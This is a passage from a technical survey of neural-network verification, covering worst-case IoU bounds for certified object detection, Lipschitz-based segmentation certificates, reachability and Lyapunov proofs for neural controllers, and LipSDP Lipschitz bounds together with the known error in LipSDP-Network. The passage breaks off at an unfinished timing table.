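Part of the error comes from treating P and I as independent in the denominator. When P is 144, the predicted box contains the whole true box, so I is 100 and the denominator is only 144. Using exact limits on the numerator and the denominator gives 64/144, or 0.444, which is still loose because the smallest intersection needs every edge to move inwards, while the largest union needs every edge of the same box to move outwards.

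Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, find the exact minimum IoU. Moving an edge away from its true position never raises the IoU, wherever the other edges are, so the worst case has every edge at one end of its interval. That leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the minimum is 64/100, reached by moving all the edges inwards. Moving them all outwards gives 100/144, shifting the box diagonally gives 81/119, and the other combinations also stay above 0.64.

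| Method | Smallest numerator used | Largest denominator used | Lower bound on IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on each operation | 64 | 180 | 0.356 |
| Exact limits on numerator and denominator | 64 | 144 | 0.444 |
| Exact minimum of the ratio | 64 | 100 | 0.640 |

Only the last method proves the property. Removing the division, as in the softmax specification, doesn't solve the problem here. An IoU of at least 0.5 is equivalent to 1.5·I − 0.5·(A + P) ≥ 0. Separate intervals for I and P give a lower bound of 96 − 122 = −26 on the left-hand side, while its value for the worst real box is 96 − 82 = 14.

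The exact minimum still treats the four edges as independent. If a perturbation can only shift the whole box, the true minimum is 0.681. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes bound propagation that keeps every bound as a linear function of the network's input. A verifier that passed such bounds through the IoU formula could preserve some of the dependence between the edges, but it would have to relax the products and the division, so it is unclear which approach would be tighter.

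### Certified object detection

Cohen and colleagues tested the exact IoU bound on two small detectors that each output a single box. One finds a handwritten digit on a 90-by-90-pixel background, and the other finds a runway in a 256-by-256 colour image. Going by their layer sizes, the networks have about 2 million and 17 million parameters, nearly all in one fully connected layer in each network. The specification requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. The table gives the percentage of images certified against white noise, where each pixel value can change independently by up to ε. CROWN computes the bounds on the network's outputs.

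| Images | ε | Interval arithmetic on IoU | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.0002 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Digits | 0.0004 | 0 | 66.6 |
| Runways | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Runways | 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Runways | 0.0008 | 0 | 27.8 |

On the runway images, a better treatment of one formula raised the certified share from 25 to 97 per cent at the lowest noise level, and it took negligible time compared with bounding the network. When interval propagation replaced CROWN for bounding the network, no box could be certified.

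The perturbations are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Robustness to a uniform brightness change is easier to certify because the input set has only one dimension. At a brightness change of 0.008, ten times as large, the method certified 66.7 per cent of runway images. The experiments used only 40 images from each dataset.

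Certification was harder when the aircraft was far from the runway. With a brightness change of 0.002, the lower bound on the IoU fell to 0.34 for one image taken from far away. The same pixel error lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. Moving each edge inward by one pixel lowers the IoU of a 10-by-10 box to 0.64, but that of a 100-by-100 box only to 0.96. A fixed IoU threshold therefore requires more precision for distant objects, and Cohen and colleagues do not settle at what distance, and with what threshold, a detector should be stable.

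A landing system needs more than a box around the runway, so Cohen and colleagues consider a pipeline in which a second network finds the runway's corners in the part of the image inside the box. Earlier work had certified such a second stage on all its test images only for white noise of up to 10⁻⁸, compared with 2·10⁻⁴ for the box detector. As a rough estimate, they take the smaller limit, 10⁻⁸, for the whole pipeline. Even this limit is not proven, because a perturbation can also move the box and so change which part of the image the second network receives.

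Most practical detectors also produce many candidate boxes and then discard duplicates, a step Cohen and colleagues do not cover. The competition's reduced YOLO benchmark is closer to these detectors. Its network divides a 52-by-52 image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, for a total of 845. The specification requires at least one box to identify the object, so duplicates do not have to be removed.

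Calculating a worst-case IoU is also useful when the intervals come from another source. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives closed formulas for boxes that share one corner with the true box. *COMMIT* (2024) bounds the IoU of three-dimensional boxes, described by position, size and rotation, for systems that combine several sensors. It obtains the intervals by randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results, here by taking medians. The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, not the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.

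### Semantic segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or car, to every pixel. The natural specification is a minimum share of correctly labelled pixels, because requiring every pixel to keep its label would be far too strict for most uses.

Relaxation-based verifiers have made little progress on segmentation at realistic sizes. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that formal methods either do not scale to networks that segment high-resolution images or give bounds too loose to be useful, and that the competition's segmentation networks had fewer than a million parameters. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilistic guarantees for segmentation instead.

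Massena and colleagues build a version of DeepLabV3, a widely used convolutional segmentation network, whose Lipschitz constant L is limited by design. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can move the full vector of scores, for all pixels and classes together, by at most Lε. A pixel's label can change only if its top two scores meet, so the gap between them gives a radius R below which no perturbation can change the label.

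The certificate becomes stronger when it considers all pixels together. An attacker has one budget for the whole image, and changing several labels requires

R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε²,

because different pixels have separate scores. To find the largest possible number of changes, we sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares, starting with the smallest, until the total exceeds ε². Take four correctly labelled pixels with radii of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.3, and a budget of 0.1. Considered one at a time, three of them could change. But the squares of the first two add up to 0.0074 and including the third gives 0.0155, which exceeds 0.01, so at most two can change in the same image. As with keypoints, a joint specification certifies more than separate ones. The count is still pessimistic, since the network may be unable to produce the particular combination of scores that the attacker needs.

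Massena and colleagues applied this to 1024-by-1024 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and compared it with SegCertify, a randomised smoothing method that they ran on an ordinary DeepLabV3 network. SegCertify can decline to label a pixel, and they counted each such pixel as an error.

| ε (ℓ2) | Method | Runs of the network per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
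| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.80% | About 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.34% | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz certificate is about 600 times faster and nearly as strong as smoothing at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, smoothing with 120 runs is 7.5 points ahead. The comparison is approximate because the two methods use different networks and the team could run SegCertify on only 100 images. In a separate test on one Lipschitz network and small pet images, smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs per image to give a better certificate.

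An ℓ2 radius of 0.1 is very small for an image with more than three million colour values. A perturbation of that size changes each value by about one seventieth of a grey level if it is spread evenly, or a single value by about 26 levels if it is concentrated there. The certificate therefore covers faint noise or a small local change, but not a shift in lighting across the whole scene.

Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel, in endoscope images. They bounded its false negative rate, the share of polyp pixels it misses. The guaranteed upper limit was 61 per cent at a radius of 0.1 and 87 per cent at 0.3. The calculation is fast enough to run during a procedure, but a surgeon could hardly rely on a guarantee that allows the network to miss more than half of the polyp.

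## Certifying controllers over many time steps

Unlike a network that estimates distance from an image, a controller affects its own next input, because its command changes the state of the machine and the new state goes back into the network. The user's requirement therefore covers a whole trajectory, such as a drone staying inside a corridor until it lands or a pendulum coming to rest upright. A verifier that follows the trajectory step by step has to use each step's over-approximation as the input set for the next, so looseness in an early step affects every later bound.

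### Joining the network to the system

Let x be the state of the machine, π(x) the network's command, and g the map from one state to the next. For a linear system,

g(x) = Ax + Bπ(x),

where A describes how the state changes without control and B describes the effect of the command. The network and the system together form a closed loop, and the trajectory from x₀ is g(x₀), g(g(x₀)) and so on.

A one-dimensional example is easy to follow by hand. Let

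g(x) = 1.2x + 0.5u, where u is −x, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

Without control, the state would grow by 20 per cent per step. With control, g(x) = 0.7x when |x| ≤ 1. For x > 1, the command stays at −1, so g(x) = 1.2x − 0.5. Negative states behave symmetrically.

Suppose x starts between 0.5 and 1. The exact next interval is [0.35, 0.7]. A verifier that first bounds the command u gets [−1, −0.5], and adding the intervals for 1.2x and 0.5u gives [0.1, 0.95]. After a second step, the computed interval is 1.445 wide and the true one is 0.245 wide, because the computed width grows by 70 per cent per step while the true width shrinks by 30 per cent. As in the earlier example network, interval arithmetic combines extremes that never occur together. Here, the upper bound combines the largest state with the weakest command. Bounding g as a whole gives the exact interval.

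### Reachability, invariance and decrease

The forward reachable set after t steps contains every state the system can be in at that time. It starts as the set of initial states, R₀, and each later set is R₍ₜ₊₁₎ = g(Rₜ). Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, use these sets to state a reach-avoid property: after N steps every trajectory must be inside a goal set, and at no step may any trajectory be in a forbidden set. If the goal is a polytope, each of its faces gives one specification,

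aᵢᵀx_N − bᵢ ≤ 0 for every x₀ in R₀,

where x_N depends on N runs of the controller. In the example, every trajectory from [0.5, 1] is within 0.1 of zero after seven steps, since 0.7⁷ is about 0.08. A proof of this kind covers only the steps up to N.

A positively invariant set is one that the system never leaves. A set E has this property if g(E) lies inside E, because the same argument then applies at the next step and at every step after it. For a box of half-width ε around zero, the specification is

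gᵢ(x) − ε ≤ 0 and −gᵢ(x) − ε ≤ 0 for every coordinate i and every x in the box.

If E also lies inside the permitted region, no trajectory that starts in E ever leaves that region. In the example, the interval from −c to c is invariant for every c up to 2.5. Above 2.5, the state grows even with the command at its limit.

Invariance does not imply that the state settles, since a trajectory could circle inside E forever. Convergence needs a Lyapunov function V, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. A common specification is

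V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) ≤ 0,

where κ is the fraction that V must lose per step. If κ is 0.1, V falls to at most 12 per cent of its initial value after 20 steps. The starting states from which the system converges to the target make up its region of attraction. In the example this region is |x| < 2.5. With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, the decrease condition holds only for |x| ≤ 5/3, so demanding a faster decrease certifies a smaller region.

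### The predictive-control experiment

Model predictive control chooses a command by planning several steps ahead. At every step it solves an optimisation problem, applies the first command of the plan, and then plans again. This can take too long on a fast machine, so engineers may train a network to imitate the planner. The planner respects the limits on the state, but its imitation may not. Fazlyab and colleagues used DeepSDP to check such a network on the unstable system

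x₁′ = 1.2x₁ + 1.2x₂ + u,
x₂′ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u,

where a prime marks the next state. Both state variables must stay between −5 and 5, and the command between −1 and 1. The second line is the one-dimensional example again.

The team computed the planner's command at 6,284 random states and trained a network on them, with two inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and one output. A trained network can output a command outside the permitted range, so they clipped it. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 takes two extra ReLU layers:

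a = relu(f(x) + 1), b = relu(2 − a), u = 1 − b.

If f(x) is 3, then a is 4, b is 0 and u is 1. If f(x) is 0.4, u is also 0.4. DeepSDP can therefore treat the clipping as part of the network.

The candidates for an invariant set were the boxes ‖x‖∞ ≤ ε. For each box, the team enclosed the next state in a polytope, with A and B in the specification matrix so that the bounds accounted for the command's dependence on the state. This was essential because separate intervals for the state and command would combine extremes that occur at opposite corners of the box. At ε = 0.65, the term 1.2(x₁ + x₂) reaches 1.56 at (0.65, 0.65), while the controller must output at least 0.91 at (−0.65, −0.65) to keep the system in the box. Separate intervals would add these values and allow x₁′ to reach at least 2.47, almost four times the limit.

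The largest invariant box the team found was ‖x‖∞ ≤ 0.65, which covers only 1.7 per cent of the permitted area. Most of this difference comes from the system's dynamics and the limit on the control input, not from the relaxation. At the corner (ε, ε), the next value of x₁ is 2.4ε + u, and u can't go below −1. Staying in the box requires 2.4ε − 1 ≤ ε, so ε can be at most 1/1.4, or about 0.714. No controller could keep the state in a larger box, and the certified half-width is 91 per cent of this limit. The remaining 9 per cent could come from the trained network, DeepSDP or both, and the experiment does not separate them.

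Half of the permitted states also lead to failure under any controller. If x₂ is above 2.5, it grows whatever the command, as in the one-dimensional example, and eventually passes 5.

Other safe states lie outside the certified box because a square is a poor shape for this system. At (5, −1.25), on the edge of the permitted region, a constant command of 0.5 holds the state there. The experiment does not show whether the trained network would handle that state safely. An ellipsoid or a slanted polytope might certify a much larger region, so 0.65 doesn't measure how much of the permitted region is safe.

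### How looseness compounds

The team also enclosed the reachable sets for the first four steps from this box, using each enclosure as the next input set. Over more steps, this procedure can fail even when each bound is fairly tight. Suppose each enclosure is 10 per cent wider than the exact image of the set before it, and the width of an image is proportional to the width of its input set. After 20 steps the computed set is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as wide as the true one, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times as wide.

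Whether this prevents a proof depends on how strongly the controller pulls the state inward. If the true set shrinks by 30 per cent per step, the computed set still shrinks by 23 per cent. If the true set shrinks by only 5 per cent, the computed set grows by 4.5 per cent. After 20 steps, the computed set is then 2.4 times as wide as the initial set, while the true set is only 0.36 times as wide. In practice the excess will probably rise above 10 per cent as the computed set widens, because a wider input set usually makes more neurons unstable and loosens the next relaxation.

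The choice of enclosing shape can cause the same problem even without a neural network. A linear system that rotates the state by 45° at each step returns a square to its starting position after eight steps. If a verifier encloses the result in an axis-aligned box after each step, the box's width grows by a factor of √2 per step, and the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

Reach-SDP applies the DeepSDP matrix inequality one step at a time. Hu and colleagues first tested it on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets. The controller was a network with 15 hidden neurons. Every trajectory had to go from a position between 2.5 and 3 to within 0.25 of zero in six steps, with limits on position and speed along the way. Reach-SDP's eight-sided polytopes fitted the exact reachable sets closely enough to prove that every trajectory met these requirements.

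Their second test was a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with 64 hidden neurons. Choosing good faces for a polytope is difficult in six dimensions, so they used ellipsoids. The proof covered ten steps, or one second of flight. In the three position coordinates, the initial ellipsoid was 0.1 wide and the goal box was 0.4, 1.0 and 1.4 wide, which left room for loose bounds. These results show that the recursion works for small networks over short horizons, but not that it would work for a minute of flight.

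### Bounding several steps together and splitting the input set

One remedy is to enclose the set less often. A verifier can join several copies of the closed loop into one large network and bound the final state directly in terms of the initial state. In the rotation example, substituting through eight steps gives the exact result x₈ = x₀. General verifiers can already process such networks. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the objective summed over a multi-step plan as a single function of all the plan's commands and minimises it with α,β-CROWN. For reachability, it still describes the step-by-step method.

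Joining all the steps into one network makes it deep, and relaxations tend to loosen as depth increases. The controller in the predictive-control experiment has 50 ReLU neurons in four layers, including its clipping layers, so 20 steps would make a network of 1,000 neurons in 80 layers. Joining a few steps at a time is a compromise. If a five-step block had the same 10 per cent excess as a single step, the factor after 20 steps would be 1.46 instead of 6.7, but a five-step bound will usually have a larger excess than a one-step bound.

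Another remedy is to split the set of initial states, follow each piece separately and combine the results. In the rotation example, cutting each side of the square into k parts lowers the final factor from 16 to 1 + 15/k. The factor is 8.5 with k = 2 (four pieces) and about 1.9 with k = 16 (256 pieces). In six dimensions, k = 16 would produce almost 17 million pieces, so the computation for each piece has to be small. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program in Reach-SDP with a linear program and recovers some of the lost tightness by splitting.

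### Proving invariance or decrease once

Proofs of invariance and Lyapunov decrease involve only one application of g, so they do not accumulate error over time steps. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a check covering every state in a region doesn't need to consider the time step or a multi-step trajectory. A loose relaxation can still make the one-step proof fail, and the proof requires first finding a suitable invariant set or Lyapunov function.

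For a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, the decrease condition is quadratic in the state and the command together, so it fits the DeepSDP framework. Fazlyab and colleagues show in their tutorial that the unknown matrix P enters the condition linearly when the rate of decrease is fixed, so a solver can search for P and the proof at the same time. More recent methods often represent V with a neural network, which can describe more complicated regions, and train it together with the controller.

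The decrease condition rarely holds everywhere, so the aim is to prove it on a set where V is below some level c. This set can have an irregular shape, and α,β-CROWN needs a box B as its input set. Requiring decrease throughout B would usually be too strict. Li and colleagues instead ask the verifier to prove that every x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ c, so x is outside the region;
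- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is still in B.

The requirement that g(x) stays in B is necessary because the next state could have a low value of V outside the box, where nothing has been proved. Shi and colleagues combine the two conditions into a single function that must be at most zero:

F(x) = min{c − V(x), relu(V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + r(x)},

where r(x) is the total distance by which the coordinates of g(x) exceed the limits of B. The first term is at most zero outside the region. The second is zero exactly when V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box.

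The decrease condition is hard to verify near the target state. V is zero at the target before and after the step, so the condition has no margin there, and a slightly loose bound makes verification fail on any small box around the target. The verifier in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) favours cuts through the target, which tightens the bounds near it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) leaves out a small set V(x) ≤ c₁ and proves that V decreases between c₁ and a higher level c₂. Trajectories then enter the small set and stay there, but the proof does not show that they reach the target.

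A Lyapunov function can also give guarantees under disturbances. Li and colleagues assume that a disturbance adds at most v to V at each step. If V is at most c now, it is at most (1 − κ)c + v after the next step, so the set where V is at most c stays invariant if v ≤ κc. With κ = 0.1 and v = 0.02, this condition holds for every certified level c of at least 0.2. The disturbances do not compound, because the decrease at each later step removes part of their effect.

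This allowance matters because the proof applies only to a model of the machine. In the competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a small ReLU network approximates the dynamics of a quadrotor so that verifiers need not handle trigonometric functions. A proof for that benchmark would extend to the original equations only if the approximation error were bounded. That error could then be treated as a disturbance.

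### Certified regions and computing time

Until recently, the usual way to train a verifiable controller was to search for states that violate the decrease condition, retrain on them, and repeat. This removes the violations that the search finds, but it doesn't make the network easy to verify. Shi and colleagues train on the verifier's bounds instead. During training, they divide the box into subregions and keep splitting those they cannot verify. After training, they pass the subregions to α,β-CROWN so it doesn't have to start from the whole box.

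The table gives their results, with the volume of the certified region as a share of the box. The last two columns compare them with the search-and-retrain method of *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, where results were available.

| System | State variables | Certified share of box | Verification time | Subregions visited | Volume against earlier method | Earlier verification time |
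|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 88% | 1.8 s | 12 | 2.1 times | 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 8% | 2.7 s | 17,940 | – | – |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 0.9% | 16 s | 41 million | – | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.0% | 49 s | 154 million | 16 times | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, state estimated from measurements | 8 | 0.1% | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion | 164 times | 8.9 hours |

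Comparing volumes exaggerates differences in size in high dimensions. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times as large in each direction, and a ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills less than 2 per cent of it. The number of subregions grew from 12 to 2.7 billion, which is a clearer sign of the limit. Without the subregions from training, α,β-CROWN did not finish the last problem in 12 hours. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only low-dimensional systems.

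The proof is harder in continuous time, where the condition becomes ∇V(x)·ẋ < 0. Here ∇V is the gradient of V and ẋ is the state's rate of change. Both vary over the input set, and linear relaxations bound their product loosely. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports verification times of 3 to 4 seconds for two-dimensional systems, compared with 2 minutes to 11 hours for dReal, an older general-purpose solver. The proof for the cart and pole took 21 hours.

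That controller's certified region had a volume of 306, against 0.93 for Shi and colleagues' method in the same comparison. Part of this difference comes from the input sets. The box that Shi and colleagues used in their own experiments has a volume of 16, too small to contain a region of 306. The two-stage method enlarges its box during training.

For the six-dimensional quadrotor, the two-stage study proved only that the set V(x) ≤ 0.2 is invariant, and the proof took 58 hours. It checked that V decreases on the thin layer between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This is enough in continuous time because a trajectory must pass through the layer to leave the set, but in discrete time a trajectory could jump over it. The study also reports a much larger region of attraction, supported only by a gradient search that found no violation.

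The evidence was weaker still for a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but longer gradient searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. The function therefore doesn't certify stability there, however many trajectories converge. The controller may still be stable, and another Lyapunov function might prove it.

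Two studies make it easier to find and check Lyapunov functions for small systems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. It verifies the decrease condition for a pendulum in under a second on average and succeeds for all four random seeds at each setting. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) constructs the Lyapunov function V to be positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. Its procedure also extends the certified region beyond the training domain without retraining. Higher-dimensional systems are left to future work.

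## Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

Each certificate so far covers one input set, and a new set needs a new calculation. A global Lipschitz constant L covers every input, and dividing the allowed change in output by L gives a perturbation size that any prediction can tolerate. It is hard to find a value of L that is provably large enough but small enough to be useful.

### From a constant to a certificate

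Suppose a regression network f outputs one number, and the user accepts changes of up to τ. For any input x0 and any perturbation δ,

|f(x0 + δ) − f(x0)| ≤ L·‖δ‖,

so the output stays within τ of f(x0) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/L. The argument uses no classes and no margin between scores, so a Lipschitz certificate applies to regression as readily as to classification. The radius τ/L is also the same at every input, including inputs that nobody has tested. If f outputs several numbers, L limits the Euclidean length of the whole output change, and therefore the change in each number.

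The certificate needs only an upper bound on the true constant. An overestimate gives a smaller radius that is still valid, but an underestimate can give false certificates. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that estimating L from gradients at randomly sampled points scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound.

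In the earlier example network, relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2), the gradient is (2, 0) where both neurons are on and shorter everywhere else, so L = 2. With τ = 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25. This radius is exact at (0.5, 0), since raising x1 by 0.25 raises the output from 1 to 1.5. But at (−0.5, 0), where both neurons are off, the output stays within 0.5 for every perturbation up to 0.71. The steepest part of the function sets the global constant, so the certified radii are smaller than they need to be where the function is flatter.

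For a classifier, the tolerance comes from the scores. The gap between the winning score and another score is a weighted sum of the outputs with weights 1 and −1. This weight vector has length √2, so a perturbation δ changes the gap by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·L).

With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the radius is about 0.21. Brau and colleagues give the general rule for other norms. In the ℓ∞ norm, for example, each score can move by L·‖δ‖, so the √2 becomes 2. In either norm, the radius depends on the input's margin, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

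The norm used for L has to match the perturbation. With n inputs, the corners of a box are √n times as far from its centre as its sides are, so an ℓ2 constant certifies only boxes with ε ≤ τ/(L·√n).

Fazlyab and colleagues also suggest using L to prove that a controller is stable, because L limits how strongly the command reacts to the state. Suppose the distance between two states grows by at most a factor of a per step without control, and a change in the command changes the next state by at most b times as much. If a + b·L is below 1, the closed loop brings any two trajectories together. This test can't work for an unstable machine, which has a > 1, because L limits the size of the controller's reaction but not its direction. In the one-dimensional system of the previous section, with a = 1.2, b = 0.5 and L = 1, the sum is 1.7, although the controller shrinks small states by 30 per cent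 per step.

### Multiplying the layer norms

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. The simplest method bounds each layer's constant separately and multiplies the results to bound the constant of the whole network. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of common activations as 1 for ReLU and tanh, ¼ for the sigmoid, ½ for softmax and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

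Multiplying the layers' norms takes very little computation, but the resulting bound can be far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

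Depth makes this worse. When a network adds the outputs of two paths, their Lipschitz constants add too, so a residual block x + φ(x) has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. Stacking twenty such blocks, each with a φ of constant 1, gives a bound of 2²⁰, or about a million.

For the example network, the product happens to be exact. Both layers have norm √2, and the true constant is 2. Two networks with a single input show what can go wrong:

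p(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|,

q(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x.

Both networks have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. In each, the first layer has weights 1 and −1, so its norm is √2. The second layer also has a norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

### LipSDP and differences between two runs

Fazlyab and colleagues obtain tighter bounds with LipSDP, a semidefinite program. Its quadratic constraints are like those of DeepSDP, but they apply to the differences between two runs of the network instead of the values in a single run.

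Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δz and Δy be the resulting differences in a neuron's input and output. If the activation function has a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere, as ReLU and tanh do, then Δy lies between 0 and Δz, so

Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

For a network f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ with one hidden layer, the biases cancel in the differences, which gives Δz = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δy. Give each neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and let T be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. LipSDP finds the smallest ρ for which some T satisfies

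[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the vector (Δx, Δy) gives

‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2·Σ λᵢΔyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum is never negative when the differences come from actual runs of the network, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. The inequality doesn't depend on an input set, so one solution gives a bound that holds for all inputs.

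For p, the two neurons have Δz₁ = Δx and Δz₂ = −Δx, and Δp = Δy₁ + Δy₂. With both multipliers equal to 1,

Δx² − Δp² = 2[Δy₁(Δx − Δy₁) + Δy₂(−Δx − Δy₂)] + (Δx − Δy₁ + Δy₂)².

The bracket contains the two slope constraints and the last term is a square, so the right-hand side is never negative. This proves |Δp| ≤ |Δx|, and LipSDP returns the true constant, 1.

For q, the output difference is Δy₁ − Δy₂. With both multipliers equal to λ, the matrix inequality requires ρ ≥ λ²/(λ − 1). This lower bound is smallest at λ = 2, where it equals 4. By symmetry, unequal multipliers cannot give a smaller ρ, so LipSDP returns √4 = 2, the same as the norm product.

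The slopes of the two neurons explain the difference. If they are s₁ and s₂, each between 0 and 1, then p has slope s₁ − s₂ and q has slope s₁ + s₂. The constraints let the two slopes vary independently in this range. This doesn't loosen the bound for p, which is steepest when one neuron is on and the other is off. It does loosen the bound for q, which would be steepest with both neurons on, and that can't happen when one receives x and the other −x.

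No bound that uses only the weights could be tighter for q, because the network relu(x + 1) − relu(1 − x) has the same weights and a slope of 2 between −1 and 1, where its biases keep both neurons active. A method needs the biases to distinguish the two networks, and LipSDP doesn't use them.

For deeper networks, the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. T contains the multipliers for all the layers, and only the last block contains the square of the output weights. The paper has three versions of the program. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, which was supposed to make it the most accurate.

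### The error in the neuron-coupling terms

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed with counterexamples that LipSDP-Network can return a number below the true constant. The error is in a lemma about pairs of neurons. DeepSDP's coupling constraints are correct because they compare two neurons in a single run, which give two points on one curve. LipSDP-Network applies the same inequality to the differences between two runs:

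(Δy₁ − Δy₂)(Δz₁ − Δz₂ − (Δy₁ − Δy₂)) ≥ 0.

But each Δy is a difference between two points on the curve, so this inequality involves four points. No single chord connects them, so the slope limit does not apply.

Pauli and colleagues give a ReLU example. In the first run the two neurons receive 0 and 1, and in the second they receive −1.5 and 0:

| | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
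| Input of neuron 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Input of neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here Δz₁ − Δz₂ is 0.5 and Δy₁ − Δy₂ is −1, so the left-hand side of the inequality is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. The first neuron's input changes more than the second's, but its output does not change because the input stays on the flat part of the ReLU.

Their other counterexample shows how badly the final bound can fail. The network

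f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

follows the cosine closely between −π/2 and π/2, so its true constant is close to 1. Its two neurons always receive the same change in input. The false inequality then forces their output changes to be equal too, and since f depends on the difference between the two outputs, LipSDP-Network concludes that f hardly changes. It accepts any positive L, however small. In reality the biases place the two neurons on different parts of the tanh curve, where its slopes differ.

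Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for diagonal T, and this version holds. The table gives the status of each version and its number of multipliers for a network with ten layers of 100 neurons.

| Version | Multipliers | Valid upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Layer | 10 | Yes |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1,000 | Yes |
| LipSDP-Network | 500,500 | No |

The error also affects *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), in which Xue, Lindemann and colleagues couple neurons up to τ positions apart (their τ is unrelated to the output tolerance). They report that raising τ improves the estimate by at least a factor of ten. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and state that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the constant. The improvement is therefore not evidence of a tighter certificate.

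### Accuracy and running time of the valid versions

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP-Neuron on digit classifiers with five hidden layers and more than 97 per cent test accuracy. Its bounds were lower than those of two competing methods, CPLip and SeqLip. The researchers conclude that these bounds almost equal the true Lipschitz constants, because they are close to a lower limit on those constants, the norm of the product of the weight matrices.

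This quantity is a lower limit on the true constant when some input gives every neuron a slope of 1 at once, as the zero input does in a tanh network without biases. Otherwise it can exceed the true constant, as it does for q, where the product of the two matrices is 2 and the true constant is 1. The quantity is always a lower limit on what LipSDP-Neuron can return, because the constraints permit every neuron to have slope 1. The experiment therefore shows that slope constraints alone could hardly give tighter bounds on these networks, but the true constants could be lower.

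The next table gives running times on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
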